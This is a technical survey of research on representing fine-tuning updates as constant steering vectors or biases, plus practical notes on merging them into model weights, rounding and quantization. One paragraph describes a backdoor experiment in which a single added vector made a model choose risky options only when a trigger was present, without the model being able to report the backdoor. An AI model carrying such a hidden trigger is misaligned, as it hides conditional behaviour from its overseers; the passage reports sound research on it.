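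The simplest case is a rank-one update, ΔW = baᵀ, which adds (aᵀx)b to the layer's output for input x. The direction b is fixed, but the coefficient aᵀx depends on the token. The table shows what two such updates, both with b = (2, 1), add to the output for three inputs.

| x | Added when a = (0.1, 0) | Added when a = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (11, −2) | (2.2, 1.1) | (−4, −2) |
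| (9, 3) | (1.8, 0.9) | (6, 3) |

Replacing the first update with the constant (2, 1) leaves a squared error of 0.7% of the update's mean squared size. For the second update, even the best constant leaves an error of 90%. A constant works for the first update because all three inputs share a large first entry, which the vector a picks out. Hidden states in real models also have a nonzero average, so training can find a similar vector.

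Absolute cosine similarity can't tell these updates apart because it ignores the signs and lengths of the vectors they add. Any rank-one update adds vectors along a single line, so the absolute cosine similarity is exactly 1 in both columns. To show that an update is nearly constant, one also has to compare the vectors' signs and lengths.

Most trained updates have a rank higher than one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original W and trains a small adapter ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The adapter can add vectors in up to r independent directions. It behaves like a rank-one update only if Ax points in nearly the same direction for all relevant inputs.

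### Adapters trained on narrow data

Wang and colleagues found adapters that act like a constant vector in Gemma 3 12B while studying out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns a fact that its training data only imply and then uses it elsewhere. For example, a model that learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may later be able to name the city. A model trained to always choose the cautious option may describe itself as cautious. An adapter on a single layer's down projection often produced these effects as well as, or better than, adapters on every layer.

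The experiment used the best layer for each task and recorded the vectors that a rank-64 adapter added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Across the 780 pairs of vectors, the absolute cosine similarity was almost always close to 1. So the adapter used about one of its 64 available directions, even on the unrelated text.

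That result does not show whether the vectors had the same sign and length. Wang and colleagues describe the adapter as adding a vector "conditionally", and they excluded very early tokens because the vectors added there sometimes became much longer. For a more direct test, they replaced the adapter with a constant vector, extracted either as the first principal component of the added vectors or as their average after rescaling each to length 1. They set its length to the average size of the adapter's output along that direction. On a task about inferring the function 3x + 2 from examples, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but less reliably, and they generalized worse. A constant therefore accounts for part of what the adapter learned.

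Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one about backdoors. The vectors can't be folded into the model's weights or biases as they are, because the code adds them only at the last token before the answer or at the tokens of a codename. Retraining with a different random seed gave vectors pointing in quite different directions, so good performance doesn't identify a unique vector.

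The backdoor task required the model to choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger. A single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, so a constant edit can produce conditional behaviour. The vector probably shifts the last token's queries towards the keys of the trigger, and so has an effect only when the prompt contains one. Restoring the original queries in all layers removed the behaviour. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

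In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for constant shifts in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or a preference for cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five positions. Adding a scaled copy of this average during generation made the fine-tuned model write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt was about something else.

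They suggest that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example has the same theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they took each fine-tuned model's hidden states and reset the component along the shift to its value in the original model. The loss on the training data rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary web text fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, which fits the overfitting account, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

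Varied training data weakens the effect. Mixing in one web text for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially, and with two web texts per example, steering with the difference had almost no effect. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. A nearly constant shift is therefore most likely after narrow training, and a general chat-tuning update is unlikely to be compressible into a bias.

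### Averaged and fitted vectors in image generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues used fixed vectors to reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning on image and video generators. This looks like a harder case because some rewards, such as one for writing the requested words, call for a different change to every picture. The researchers took eight public generators that other groups had tuned with reinforcement learning, froze the original version of each, and added vectors to the outputs of its blocks. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, 65 times fewer than the 18.8 million in the adapter they replace.

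They compared two ways of choosing the vectors. The first averages the difference between the tuned and original models' hidden states over prompts, tokens and sampling steps. The second fits the vectors by gradient descent so that the frozen model's output comes as close as possible to the tuned model's. These models output a velocity, which the sampler uses to move a noisy image at each step. Neither method uses the reward. The table gives the share of the tuned model's reward gain that each recovered.

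| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and layout | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
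| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The averaged vectors did worse than the fitted ones for different reasons on different rewards. On PickScore, they had nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the fitted vectors' length increased the gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. On text rendering, their direction was wrong, since the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to them achieved 96% of the fitted vectors' gain alone. An average minimizes the squared error in the hidden states, but later layers can amplify a small component of the hidden state and filter out a large one. Fitting to the output accounts for this.

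Reinforcement learning can also find such vectors without a tuned model to copy. On SD3.5-M, training only the vectors, starting from zero, achieved 103.6% of the tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on text rendering. The fitted vectors therefore fell short on these two rewards because of the fitting, not because they were constant.

LoRA adapters with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage on the models tuned with reinforcement learning, even though an adapter's output can vary with the input. On Wan2.1 the adapter did worse than the vectors, recovering 69.7% of the gain. With DreamBooth, a supervised method that teaches an image model to draw a particular new subject, fixed vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, but adapters of the same size recovered more. Constant vectors seem to work best when the original model can already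 do most of what the training rewards.

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the frozen network must turn them into changes that suit each prompt. In SD3.5-M, this happens mainly where image tokens attend to text tokens. Suppose an edit adds δ to the value of every text token but leaves the image tokens' values alone. If an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text, its head output moves by mδ. The usual argument that attention passes on a constant unchanged does not apply, because only the weights on text tokens count and they sum to m. A shift κ in the text keys also changes the share itself, from m to m′, where

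m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q · κ/√d)

Here q is the image token's query and d is the width of the head. If the exponential equals 2, a share of 0.2 becomes 1/3. Both m and q depend on the prompt, so a fixed shift has a different effect on each image. When the researchers gave image tokens the original model's text keys and values, the steered model kept only 20.5% of its text-rendering gain and 10.5% of its PickScore gain. The tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5%, which suggests their weight updates work in much the same way.

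The vectors for SD3.5-M do not fold into one set of stored biases. The model runs twice at each sampling step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two velocities as

v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty)

Each pass has its own vectors, but both passes use the same weights. If a shared vector changed both velocities by the same Δ, the result would change by wΔ + (1 − w)Δ = Δ, so the guidance strength w could not amplify the change. The vectors also differ between early and late sampling steps, but this matters less, since using one set for all steps gave nearly the same gain.

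FLUX.1-dev runs only one pass per step, so a single set of vectors for all steps would be constant. But a bias on a branch's last projection could not reproduce them wherever a timestep-dependent gate multiplies the branch's output.

### Training only the biases

If training adjusts only a vector at the end of each block, the update is constant by construction. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, this restriction lowered mean accuracy by less than a point for two models, compared with training all weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 42.9% with vectors and 43.8% with full training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.7% to 25.8% with vectors and to 26.4% with full training, a gap smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds in the fully tuned model.

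The restriction lowers accuracy more in some other models. Sinii and colleagues suspected this was because the vector is the same at every token, and tested this by replacing each vector s with a rank-4 adapter on the down projection. The block's output then changes by BAm instead of s, where m is the input to the down projection. The table shows accuracy when they trained and tested on the same dataset.

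| Model | Dataset | One vector per block | Rank-4 adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The adapter nearly closed the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which supports the idea that recovering some of the lost accuracy requires a shift that varies with the token. In the base Llama it closed about 40–60% of the gap, so Sinii and colleagues' claim that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap" is too strong. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the constant vector did better than the adapter on GSM8K.

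Trained vectors can also work in a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. Other transfers were much less successful, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B than with none. An engineer who copies trained biases from one model to another therefore has to test the result, even if all the shapes match.

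A constant shift doesn't stay constant as it passes through later layers. The researchers added a trained vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the resulting change in every later hidden state. One layer later, each token's change still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average change. The similarity then fell gradually, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the output. Several layers after the update, the differences between an original and a fine-tuned model may therefore vary a lot between tokens, even if the update is an exact bias.

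### Changes that a vector before the MLP misses

Adila and colleagues compare steering and fine-tuning for small changes to a gated MLP, W_d(φ(W_g u) ⊙ W_u u). Write g = W_g u and p = W_u u for the outputs of the gate and up projections, and m = φ(g) ⊙ p for the input to the down projection. If steering changes the MLP's input by Δu, its output changes to first order by

W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ p ⊙ (W_g Δu) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δu)]

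If fine-tuning changes the three weight matrices instead, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ p ⊙ (ΔW_g u) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u u)]

The brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_gΔu = ΔW_g u and W_uΔu = ΔW_u u. A single Δu can rarely meet both conditions, which in Llama-3-8B are 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns.

The term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from the change to the down projection, has no counterpart in the first formula. Steering after the MLP can supply this term directly because it adds to the down projection's output. Adila and colleagues edit the output of the whole block, which also reflects the changes that fine-tuning makes to attention.

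Their adapters are not biases. They replace the block's output h with

h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ maps h to a few numbers, often 8, and W₂ maps the result back. The added vector depends on h. Even if φ is the identity, the edit multiplies the residual stream by I + W₂W₁, and the skip connection has no weights to absorb that. With one number in the middle, the linear version adds (w₁ · h)w₂, a fixed direction with a varying weight.

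They also tested a true constant, one trained vector per block. The table compares it with rank-1 and rank-8 linear adapters, showing each method's average difference from full supervised fine-tuning over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Constant vector | Rank 1 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

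Letting the weight vary with the token made a large difference in Gemma and a moderate one in Qwen, but didn't help the Llama model. Results also varied widely between tasks. On ListOps, which asks for the value of long nested expressions, Qwen scored 65.3% with the constant vector and 74.0% with the rank-8 adapter, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning. The resemblance between fine-tuning and steering therefore doesn't mean that a bias can replace fine-tuning, because much of the match depends on adapters whose output changes with the hidden state. The derivation also covers only small changes, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge.

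### Converting an adapter into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a steering vector from a trained adapter. They give the adapter an adjustable strength s, so that the weights become W + sΔW, and ask how a later hidden state h(x, s) responds. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative still depends on the input x, but averaging it over sample text gives one vector v. Steering then adds sv. Each behaviour's adapter gives its own vector, and steering towards several behaviours at once means adding these vectors.

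The first approximation replaces a curve with its tangent. If an adapter changes a single linear layer, the layer's output is exactly linear in s, so the tangent is exact and v is the average change ΔWx̄. With two adapted layers, the changes multiply, so the output is no longer linear in s. Suppose each layer multiplies a number x by 1, and each adapter raises that factor to 1 + 0.5s. At full strength the output is 2.25x, but the tangent predicts 2x. The bound on this error grows with the square of the strength and with the size of the second derivatives. The second approximation replaces each token's derivative with the average, which works only if the derivative varies little between inputs.

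Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of merging adapters, to make the tangent more accurate. It adds learned correction terms for combinations of behaviours and adjusts their strengths to keep the relevant second derivatives small.

They tested the vectors on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They steered three models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, at a single layer, towards every combination of the styles. A classifier judged whether the requested styles were present. Average adherence was 46.4% with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% with plain addition of the adapters. The best competing method, an input-dependent one from Rodríguez and colleagues, reached 30.3%, and a difference of means reached 27.4%.

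Most of that lead comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where first-order steering scored 64.7% and the best competitor scored 25.4%. The lead was 3.3 points in Mistral-7B and 0.7 points in Gemma-4-E2B, which is well within the margin of error for the individual styles.

The merged weights did far better, with an average adherence of 79.9%. The gap was largest for analogies, where adherence was 19.8% with the vectors and 74.8% with the weights. For bullet points, the figures were 65.9% and 94.4%. Some of the difference may arise because the merged adapters changed every layer, while the vectors changed only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much adherence is lost by making the shift constant.

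### Equal scores from different functions

Two models can have the same average benchmark score or reward while behaving differently. If one model answers only questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test correctly and another answers only questions 3 to 10 correctly, both score 80% but they differ on four questions. On Wan2.1, the steered model's recovery was 111.9%, while a perfect copy of the tuned model would score 100%, which is a clear sign that the two models compute different things. The fully tuned and bias-only versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B have similar overall averages, but they scored 30.0% and 18.9% on AIME 2024, and 13.3% and 17.8% on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference.

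Meral and colleagues provide the best evidence that fitted vectors can match the tuned model in more than its score. In cases where the original SD3.5-M failed and the tuned model succeeded, the vectors succeeded 91.4% of the time for objects and layout and 75.3% for text. When rerun from different random noise, the tuned model succeeded in 93.3% and 71.6% of these cases, respectively. The vectors for PickScore also reproduced side effects that the fit did not target through any reward. For example, colour variation fell to 54% of the original level, compared with 55% in the tuned model.

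A bias can replace ΔW exactly only if ΔW(x − x̄) is zero for every x the layer can receive. A trained update will almost never satisfy this, even if it comes close on typical text. Storing W + ΔW keeps the tuned model's exact behaviour and also adds no operation at inference. If an approximation is good enough, the comparison between the constant-vector model and the tuned model should include next-token probabilities on varied text, including text unrelated to the training task, because an average score can hide differences.

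## Merging in practice: cost, precision and file formats

Merging a steering vector into the model saves very little arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B, the down projection turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, which takes about 117 million multiplications and additions per token. Adding the vector to the result takes another 4,096 additions, or 0.0035% as many. Merging can still save a noticeable amount of time, because interrupting a fast model to run extra code often takes far longer than the additions.

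### What a separate edit costs

The arithmetic is even smaller as a share of the whole model's computation. Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that one vector adds about 0.00019% to the computation of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives 0.000032% for Llama-2-7B. Wu's figure is about six times higher because the formula for the full model leaves out the MLPs and counts each multiplication and addition pair as one operation.

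Measured overhead varies much more. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports that adding a vector during text generation causes no measurable delay, and *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible overhead for fixed vectors in Gemma 2. In *Dr. No* (2026), hooks that steer a vision-language model raised the time for ten questions from 839 to 847 milliseconds, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Attaching the hooks took another 2.9 seconds per session.

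*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports a much larger delay in a robot-control model, where a hook added 30.85 milliseconds to a call that normally takes 127.12. Plain vector addition took about as long as a method that multiplies by a matrix, so the paper attributes the delay to the hook mechanism rather than the arithmetic. The hook ran ten times per call, adding about 3 milliseconds each time. A Python function call usually takes far less time than that, so the hook may also have kept the model from using faster compiled code.

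Hooks interfere with such optimizations. *Sol-H3* (2026) describes a fast runtime for a video generator. The runtime uses its fused adapter kernels only if the projections have no hooks, and otherwise falls back to slower standard code. Serving engines often record the sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for each new token. A Python hook attached after the recording never runs during the replay, so the edit silently does nothing.

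In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM instead of using ordinary hooks. They timed it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors of zeros, which take as long to add as any others but leave the output length unchanged. With one request at a time, vLLM without steering took 14.8 milliseconds per token. Steering one layer added 1.7 milliseconds, and steering the other 27 layers as well added another 2.3. Most of the 1.7 milliseconds is therefore fixed overhead from having steering switched on.

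Low-rank adapters require more computation because each one needs two small matrix multiplications at every layer it changes. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) measured vLLM's standard adapter code on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results for one rank-64 adapter alongside the steering measurements.

| Separate edit | Without it | With it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in a robot-control model (*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*) | 127 ms per call | 158 ms | 24% |
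| Hooks in a vision-language model (*Dr. No*) | 839 ms per ten questions | 847 ms | 1% |
| Vector at one layer, single request (Xu and colleagues) | 67.8 tokens/s | 60.6 tokens/s | 12% |
| Vectors at all 28 layers, single request (Xu and colleagues) | 67.8 tokens/s | 53.3 tokens/s | 27% |
| Vectors at all 28 layers, many long requests (Xu and colleagues) | 7,563 tokens/s | 7,074 tokens/s | 7% |
| Adapter on 16-bit weights (Tran and Yu) | – | – | 16% |
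| Adapter on 8-bit weights (Tran and Yu) | – | – | 26% |
| Adapter on 4-bit weights (Tran and Yu) | – | – | 43% |

The adapter takes a larger share of the running time as the base weights shrink, because the main multiplication gets faster and the adapter's small operations do not. On an H100 GPU, vLLM's adapter operations take about 13 microseconds per projection, although reading the adapter's weights takes only about one. *zFLoRA* (2025) also reports that running an adapter's operations separately takes much longer than expected from the amount of arithmetic, while a layer that fuses the adapter with the base weights has almost no overhead.

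A merged scaling vector adds no operations, so the merged model runs as fast as the original. A merged bias adds almost no time, since matrix-multiplication code can usually add it while writing out the result. The "without" column is therefore a good estimate of a merged model's speed.

For many users, the choice of software matters more than these percentages. On long batches with steering at every layer, Xu and colleagues measured 7,074 tokens per second in their vLLM-based system, 653 in pyreft and 317 in repeng. The two libraries run on Hugging Face's Transformers with fixed batches, so most of the gap comes from the engine rather than from how they add vectors. If using hooks would mean giving up a fast engine, merging could increase throughput by a factor of ten or more.

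Merging takes time and computation, which matters if the software repeats it for each request. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examined an image-generation service that loads and merges adapters on demand. Requests took 23.6 seconds without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one. Loading the adapter took 4.4 seconds on average, which accounts for less than a third of the difference. *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (2025) estimates that merging a rank-128 adapter into Llama-2-7B takes 1.67 trillion operations. If the engine repeats the merge during inference, the first token takes over 50% longer for short prompts, but merging once in advance does not affect that time.

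Merging vectors takes much less computation than merging adapters. Folding a full set of IA3 vectors into Llama-2-7B takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, about 660 times fewer than the rank-128 adapter requires. Folding one steering vector into a bias takes at most 4,096 additions.

### Which models have room for a bias

Any software that loads the original model can also load one with a merged scaling vector. A merged bias, however, needs a place in both the file and the code that builds the model. The table describes Hugging Face's Transformers library, where flags in a model's configuration file turn on some of the biases.

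| Model | Bias on the output projection | Bias on the down projection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 | Only with `attention_bias` | Only with `mlp_bias` |
| Qwen2.5 | No | No |
| Qwen3 (dense) | Only with `attention_bias` | No |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Yes, one per expert |

The released Llama 3 and Qwen3 models have these flags off. gpt-oss has two biases on these projections, an exception to van Breugel and colleagues' finding that modern language models have none there.

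Each flag creates more biases than a single edit needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, `mlp_bias` adds a bias to the gate, up and down projections of all 32 blocks. That makes about a million new numbers, or 2 MB at 16 bits, to store one vector of 4,096. The remaining values have to be zero, and the engineer should write those zeros to the file because programs differ in how they fill in missing parameters.

Serving engines have their own model code, which may treat biases differently. vLLM's Llama code supports both flags, and llama.cpp, an engine for running models on personal computers, treats both biases as optional for Llama-type models. But vLLM's Qwen3 code has built the output projection without a bias regardless of the flag. The 2025 versions of vLLM's Llama loader also skipped any stored bias that had no matching parameter, so an engineer who adds the bias to the file but forgets to set the flag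 could load the model without an error and get the unedited behaviour.

Splitting a model across GPUs can also cause the bias to be added more than once. Each GPU computes part of the down projection's sum, and the engine adds the parts. If each of four GPUs added the bias to its part, the residual stream would move by 4v instead of v, so the engine has to add the bias on only one GPU. vLLM does this, but custom serving code may not.

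If the standard model code has no parameter to hold the edit, an engineer can supply custom code with the checkpoint. jujipotle's example of loading a LLaMA model with the intervention built in sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets a repository run its own Python code on the user's machine. Many organizations forbid this setting for security reasons, and custom code also brings back much of the integration work that merging was supposed to remove.

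An existing bias elsewhere can sometimes help. Qwen2.5 has value biases, and a constant added to the values passes through attention unchanged. But each block in Qwen2.5-7B has only 512 value biases, so the vectors they can add to the 3,584-dimensional residual stream lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions. Most steering vectors lie largely outside that subspace.

### A merge from start to finish

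Suppose a hook adds 4v to the output of `model.layers[15]` in Llama-3.1-8B at every token. This module is block 15, counting from zero, so 4v belongs in that block's down projection as a bias. An engineer can easily pick the wrong block because the list of hidden states that Transformers returns starts with the embeddings, which puts the output of `layers[15]` at index 16. The engineer also has to check that no norm comes between the down projection and the residual stream.

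The engineer then computes the new bias, b + 4v, in 32-bit floating point and rounds it once to the file's format. If several edits affect the same parameter, the engineer should combine them before rounding. *Sol-H3* does this for the bias corrections in its adapters, adding them in 32-bit and then converting the result. Scaling vectors should also be applied in 32-bit and the result rounded once.

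The engineer then writes the bias into the checkpoint, fills the other new biases with zeros, turns on `mlp_bias` and saves the model under a new name so that the original checkpoint stays untouched. The safest way to switch off the hook is to load the saved file in a fresh process, which also tests whether the file is complete.

Finally, the engineer checks the merge by running the hooked and merged models on the same prompts and comparing the logits at every position. The prompts should include short and long texts, code, several languages, conversations with a system prompt, and batches with padding. Running both models in 32-bit first makes algebraic mistakes easier to see, because rounding differences are then tiny. The engineer should also run the unedited model to measure how much the edit itself changes the logits. If that change is about 1 and the hooked and merged models differ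 by 0.0001, the merge is very likely correct, but the same difference shows very little if the edit changes the logits by only 0.0002.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The merged model matches the unedited one | The engine didn't load the bias, or a small scale disappeared in rounding |
| The merged model matches a hook at twice the strength | The hook is still on |
| The models match in 32-bit but differ slightly in 16-bit | Ordinary rounding |
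| The models already differ at prompt tokens | The hook skips the prompt, or the bias is in the wrong block |

The engineer should repeat the test in the engine that will serve the model, comparing next-token probabilities as well as generated text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows.

### Rounding in 16-bit formats

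Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so multiplying a weight by a scale close to 1 may leave it unchanged. For example, a scale of 1.003 takes 1.25 to 1.25375, which rounds back to 1.25. The same scale takes 1.5 to 1.5045, which rounds to 1.5078, an increase of 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

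The same pattern repeats at every power of two. In bfloat16, a scale within about 0.2% of 1 changes no weights. A scale that differs from 1 by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% changes some weights too much and others not at all, and a larger difference changes every nonzero weight. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has eight times finer spacing, so its limits are about 0.02% and 0.05% for weights in its normal range. Scaling by 2, 0.5 or −1 causes no rounding in either format, unless the result is too large or too small to store.

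This matters for IA3, whose vectors start at one and may stay close to it after short training. A vector stored separately can keep these values in 32-bit precision, and its effect then depends only on how precisely the model computes the activations.

*Sol-H3* measured a similar loss for a low-rank adapter on MiniMax-H3, a model that generates video with sound. The test compared the model's first prediction for one prompt with that of the original setup, which keeps the adapter separate. Merging the adapter into bfloat16 weights changed the prediction by 35.26%, even with the linear layers computing in 32-bit. Keeping the merged weights in 32-bit as well reduced the change to 6.24%. Running the separate adapter in 32-bit changed the prediction by 6.08%, so about 6% comes from using different arithmetic. Most of the rest comes from rounding the merged weights.

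The errors are visible in that system. In one example, merging changed the timing and appearance of a burst of butterflies in the video. The merged model is therefore not an exact copy, but the video isn't necessarily worse, and the public runtime still merges adapters by default.

Adding a vector v through the bias can give a different result from adding it in a hook, because the rounding happens at different points. The GPU usually adds up a matrix product in 32-bit, adds the bias, and then rounds the total to bfloat16. A hook adds v after the product has been rounded, and the sum is rounded again. For example, suppose one entry of the product is 1.003 and the matching entry of v is 0.003. The hook receives 1 and adds 0.003, and the sum rounds back to 1. With v in the bias, the total is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078.

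The difference can be larger in the residual stream. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so a hook that adds 0.2 to an entry of 100 has no effect. If the down projection outputs 0.1 for that entry, a merged bias of 0.2 raises the output to about 0.3, and adding this to 100 gives 100.5 after rounding. In both examples the merged model is closer to the exact sum than the hooked one, although this isn't true for every number. A correct merge would therefore fail a test that requires identical bits.

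### IA3 and quantized weights in PEFT

PEFT is Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. Hugging Face's *IA3* page recommends targeting k_proj, v_proj and down_proj, and listing down_proj as a feedforward module so that PEFT scales that layer's input instead of its output. If down_proj were targeted but not listed as a feedforward module, PEFT would train and merge a different edit.

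Hugging Face's *Tuners* page describes two ways to merge. `merge_adapter` changes the weights but keeps the adapter in memory, so `unmerge_adapter` can reverse the change. `merge_and_unload` discards the adapter and returns a model with the original architecture. An optional safe mode works on a copy of the weights and checks for invalid numbers (NaNs) before replacing the originals. The check catches broken adapters, but not a scale that disappears in rounding or an edit at the wrong layer.

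PEFT also has to recognize the layer's class. A user reports in the forum post *Peft 0.18.1 crashing when fine-tuning* that PEFT rejected Gemma 4 E2B because the model wraps a standard linear layer in a custom class. Editing the tensors directly avoids this problem but bypasses PEFT's checks.

Merging is harder when the model is quantized. According to Hugging Face's *Quantization* guide, IA3 works on models quantized with the bitsandbytes library, but that covers attaching and training the vectors, not merging them. In the port of PEFT's code reproduced on MindNLP's *IA3* page, `merge_and_unload` stops with an error if the model is in 8-bit or 4-bit mode.

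Hugging Face warns that with torchao, another quantization library, merging works correctly only for LoRA on 8-bit weights. Other combinations will probably raise an error, and any that don't will still give wrong results. Merging is impossible for AQLM weights and unsupported for models from Intel Neural Compressor. In March 2026, BenjaminBossan (2026) was working on a more general system for using PEFT methods with quantized models, so these limits may change.

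The usual workaround is to convert the weights back to 16-bit before merging. A forum thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, repeats this advice for adapters trained on a 4-bit model. The engineer can then serve the merged model in 16-bit, which takes about four times the memory of 4-bit, or quantize it again, which may introduce new errors. If the vector came from the original 16-bit model, it makes more sense to merge into that model and quantize afterwards.

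The reason for the caution is that low-precision grids are coarse. Tran and Yu point out that merging changes a weight only if the update is larger than half a step of the grid. Suppose a 4-bit format represents each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 times 0.02. Multiplying a weight of 0.10 by 1.05 gives 0.105, which rounds back to 0.10. The same scaling would leave all 16 possible weights unchanged.

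A scale on a layer's output can avoid the problem. Many formats give each row, or each group of weights within a row, its own multiplier. In the example, the engineer can keep the whole numbers and change the multiplier from 0.02 to 0.021, so 0.10 becomes exactly 0.105. This works for IA3's key and value vectors, which scale rows. It generally fails for the down projection's vector, which scales columns, because neighbouring columns usually share a multiplier. It also fails in formats such as MXFP4, which allow only power-of-two multipliers.

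Biases are easier to edit because quantized models usually keep them at 16-bit precision or higher. If the layer already has a bias, an engineer can add v to it without changing the quantized weights.

### Switching, adjusting and undoing an edit

A merged edit applies to every request the model serves, so requests that need different edits can't share a batch. Tran and Yu give this as one reason serving engines keep adapters separate. With separate steering vectors, the engine can look up the right one for each request, and Xu and colleagues let each request carry its own vector settings.

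Support for using different adapters within one batch varies by method. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes loading several named adapters into one model and switching between them. But according to Hugging Face's *Releases* page for PEFT, only the LoRA and RoAd methods could mix adapters in a batch in version 0.18.0. A PEFT user with several IA3 adapters would have to group requests by adapter, even though IA3's arithmetic would allow mixing them.

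An edit's strength is easier to adjust before the vector v is merged into the bias b. With a hook, changing the strength from 4 to 6 means changing one number, but after a merge the bias has to be rewritten, preferably as b + 6v computed from the original b so that rounding errors from the first merge don't carry over. It therefore makes sense to search for the best strength with a hook and merge only the final choice.

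Undoing a merge is simple if the original checkpoint exists. Without it, the engineer can subtract the vector from the bias. If the layer originally had no bias, setting the new one to zero restores the layer exactly. If it had one, subtraction may not recover the exact value because of rounding. For example, adding 1 to a bias of 0.01 gives 1.0078 in bfloat16, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0078.

Undoing a scale requires division, which restores most weights only approximately because of rounding and cannot recover weights that the merge multiplied by zero. PEFT's code for IA3 adds 10⁻⁸ to the scale to avoid dividing by zero, so those weights stay zero after unmerging. The code also issues a warning that the result can be inaccurate.

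Very small scales can cause the same loss. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suppress selected attention heads in medical vision-language models by multiplying their outputs by a factor close to zero at every token. Merging a factor of 10⁻⁶ would turn a weight of 0.01 into 10⁻⁸, which float16 rounds to zero. Bfloat16 can still store 10⁻⁸ because it covers almost the same range as 32-bit floats.

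In MindNLP's port, switching to another IA3 adapter first unmerges the current one. Rounding errors could therefore build up in the base weights with repeated switching. Reloading the original weights from time to time prevents this.

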